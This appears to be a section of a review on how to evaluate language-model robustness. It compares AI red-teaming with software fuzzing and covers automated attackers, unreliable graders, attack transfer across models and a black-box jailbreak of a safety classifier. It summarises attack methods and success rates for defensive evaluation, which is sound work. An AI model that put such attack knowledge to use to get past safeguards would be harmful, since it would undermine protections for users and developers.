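GPT-Red succeeded far more often than the human red-teamers when attacking GPT-5.1. Even GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the humans with a single attack written without practice. The comparison probably favours GPT-Red somewhat, because it could practise on GPT-5.1, while the human competitors divided their time among 13 models and GPT-5.1 joined partway through. Still, this is a large change from the 2025 contest, where the best individual beat the automated search.

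OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate against the new model was below 4%. This is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red but weaker evidence about other attackers, just as a different fuzzer may still find bugs in a program that has survived months of testing with one. When researchers tested GPT-5.6 on difficult attacks and tasks they had kept out of the training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. A buyer should probably give these figures more weight than the result against GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set saved from the human competition, but the set was fixed, so the attackers could not adapt to the new model.

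Other systems use AI agents to redesign the search itself. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new attack algorithms and reached a 100% success rate against SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated methods in the same test. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent rewrote the attack strategy after each round of results, which raised average success by 17 percentage points over the strongest earlier method. A defence that has survived only the standard automated attacks of 2025 has therefore passed a fairly easy test.

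### Graders are a poor substitute for a crash detector

The comparison with fuzzing is weakest for the oracle. AddressSanitizer is almost always right when it reports a memory error, but red-teamers usually rely on another model to decide whether a model's reply is harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks automatic graders against human judgments of 6,642 replies. One grader had flagged all of them as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a balanced selection of these replies, four other graders did little better than chance on average. The graders were older open models, and the replies were all hard cases because the first grader had removed the obvious refusals, so the result doesn't mean that a current grader can't recognize a refusal.

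A grader's false positives matter more when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless replies. If an attack tries 10,000 variations of a request, the grader will report about ten successes even if the model never does anything harmful. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

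Graders can also make a model look too safe. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested several graders on 596 human-labelled replies. A classifier built for the task had 84% precision and 97% recall. Three general chat models had 81% to 94% precision, but 6% to 65% recall. If these rates carried over to 1,000 replies of which 100 were harmful, the classifier would report an attack success rate of about 12%, and the chat model with the lowest recall would report less than 1%.

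Using several graders may not solve this. The study of Anthropic's models counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five graders agreed, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes cases where nearly all the graders agreed and were wrong. The first study's graders were newer and may well be better, but their agreement alone doesn't show that.

Even a human label of "harmful" is closer to a crash than to a working exploit. The labellers judged whether the model had tried to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. Judging whether the instructions would work takes an expert in the subject, and testing them may be too dangerous.

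Checking what an assistant did is much easier than checking what it said. A program can check whether the shop's assistant issued a refund, and Dziemian and colleagues used such checks in most of their scenarios. Claims about forbidden actions are therefore usually better supported than claims about harmful text, provided the testing software works. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) reports that fixing bugs in existing attack tools raised measured success rates by up to 28%, so some models had looked robust only because the tools were broken.

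### A weakness with no line to patch

A programmer can fix the shop's order page by adding a check and then rerun the attack to confirm that it fails. A model has no line of code where its developers could add such a check. They can train it on successful attacks or put a filter in front of it, but neither shows that they have removed the underlying weakness.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on their work at Microsoft, describes traditional vulnerabilities as usually reproducible and explainable, with severity that is fairly easy to judge. By contrast, when a prompt produces a harmful reply, testers often don't know how likely it is to recur, why it happened or which other prompts would have the same effect. People may also disagree about whether the reply was harmful.

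Retraining can still help a lot. On one difficult class of attack, GPT-5.1 resisted 5% of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 96%. But an update can make a model less robust. In the study of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 gave 620 harmful replies to 7,826 harmful requests, and its successor, Fable 5.1, gave 1,282 to the same requests. A robustness claim therefore applies only to the version tested, and the developer has to repeat the tests for each new version.

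### Attacks that work sometimes, and on many models

A crafted image file that crashes the shop's parser will usually crash it every time, but a model can give different answers to the same prompt. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

A single failed attack is weak evidence that a system is robust. If an attack works once in 200 attempts, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see it fail, but an attacker who tries it 1,000 times has a 99% chance of success. To be 95% confident that its success rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. Neither that result nor the Good–Turing estimate covers an attacker who deliberately tries something different.

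Several successful attacks can exploit the same weakness, so the number of successes is also a poor measure of the number of weaknesses. The competition produced 8,648 successes, and the total for each model rose at a roughly steady rate. That rise doesn't show that the supply of weaknesses is limitless, because the organizers removed only exact duplicates and people adapted attacks that had already worked. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. AFL's counts of "unique" crashes were misleading in the same way.

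A software exploit works on another program only if the two share the flawed code or repeat the same mistake. AI models from different companies seem to share many weaknesses. The 44 saved attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5.

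A vendor that tests only its own model may therefore miss attacks that people have already found elsewhere. Attacks that broke the strongest models are the most useful to reuse. A vendor also gains less than it might expect from using several models as attackers or graders, because the models may share blind spots.

### Whether human red-teamers will still matter

The case that AI attackers will make human testing marginal has become much stronger since 2025. GPT-Red beat people on scenarios that people had helped make difficult, and it can make far more attempts. In the study of Anthropic's models, an attacking model found harmful replies in every category without a human expert. Earlier, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reported that automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones on most of the challenges it examined, although people sometimes did better when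 a challenge needed creative reasoning.

Automation can also take over the preparation. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that chooses and runs the attacks after a person states the goal. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers estimate that this reduces weeks of work to hours, but they work for Dreadnode, which makes the agent, so their estimate may be generous.

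The opposing argument is that people remain necessary for finding new kinds of failure. Wallace and colleagues themselves say that GPT-Red's result doesn't show that it is always better than human red-teamers, who may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it does not try. GPT-Red was also trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks that develop over several messages.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give examples from more than 80 operations. They examined how a chatbot replies to someone who is grieving or considering self-harm, and worked with experts in psychology and medicine to define a bad reply. They also connected a model to speech software to test whether it could run a phone scam from start to finish. In another product, they found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, the video library, that could let an attacker reach the company's internal systems. A search for harmful prompts would have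 missed this, though an ordinary vulnerability scan might have caught it.

An attack on one of Anthropic's safeguards offers some support to both sides. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the attack, which needed no access to the safeguard's internal workings. Anthropic says it is the first fully automated attack of this kind it knows of to succeed against that safeguard. People spent months developing the method, but the attack then ran by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Persic and colleagues still relied on human red-teamers to analyse the robustness of a newer version of the safeguard.

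The two positions partly concern different jobs. AI attackers now seem better than most people at finding failures that somebody has already defined and a program can detect, and their advantage will probably grow. Deciding what should count as a failure is more like a penetration tester knowing that a shop's orders are private. The evidence that only people can do this is weaker, since much of it comes from professional red-teamers describing their work before the current models existed. A fairer test would give people and AI attackers a new product with no list of forbidden behaviour, and have independent judges compare the problems each group found.

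### What different claims would require

Nasr and colleagues point out that a test that a defence passes can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", however strong the attackers are. Some defences don't rely on the model's judgment. For example, an assistant can commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, so the text can't add new actions. The researchers didn't test such designs because most of their attacks were guaranteed to fail against them. However, these designs suit only some tasks.

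A simpler option is for the shop to have ordinary code reject any refund over $50 unless an employee approves it. The assistant might still fall for a malicious email, but it could not issue a larger refund by itself unless the code had a flaw, which a penetration tester could look for.

The table lists claims roughly from weakest to strongest. "Software" and "AI" show which kind of evidence supports the testing suggested in each row.

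| Claim | Testing it would need | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model resists the attacks on a published list | Several runs of each attack, with people checking a sample of the grader's decisions | AI |
| Attackers with little skill will rarely succeed | Automated attacks adapted to this defence, restarted many times, with the number of attempts stated | AI |
| Skilled attackers will rarely succeed within a stated amount of effort | The same, plus trained AI attackers, several experts who know how the defence works, and attacks that broke other models | AI; software for using varied testers |
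| Few serious weaknesses remain undiscovered | Separate teams using different methods, an estimate based on the overlap in their findings, and another round after the fixes | Software |
| Later versions will be at least as robust | All of these tests again for every release | Both |
| The assistant cannot issue a large refund without approval, whatever the model outputs | A limit in ordinary code outside the model, and a penetration test or proof of that code | Software |
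| No input can make the model misbehave | A proof based on an exact definition of misbehaviour, since no number of failed attacks would be enough | Software |
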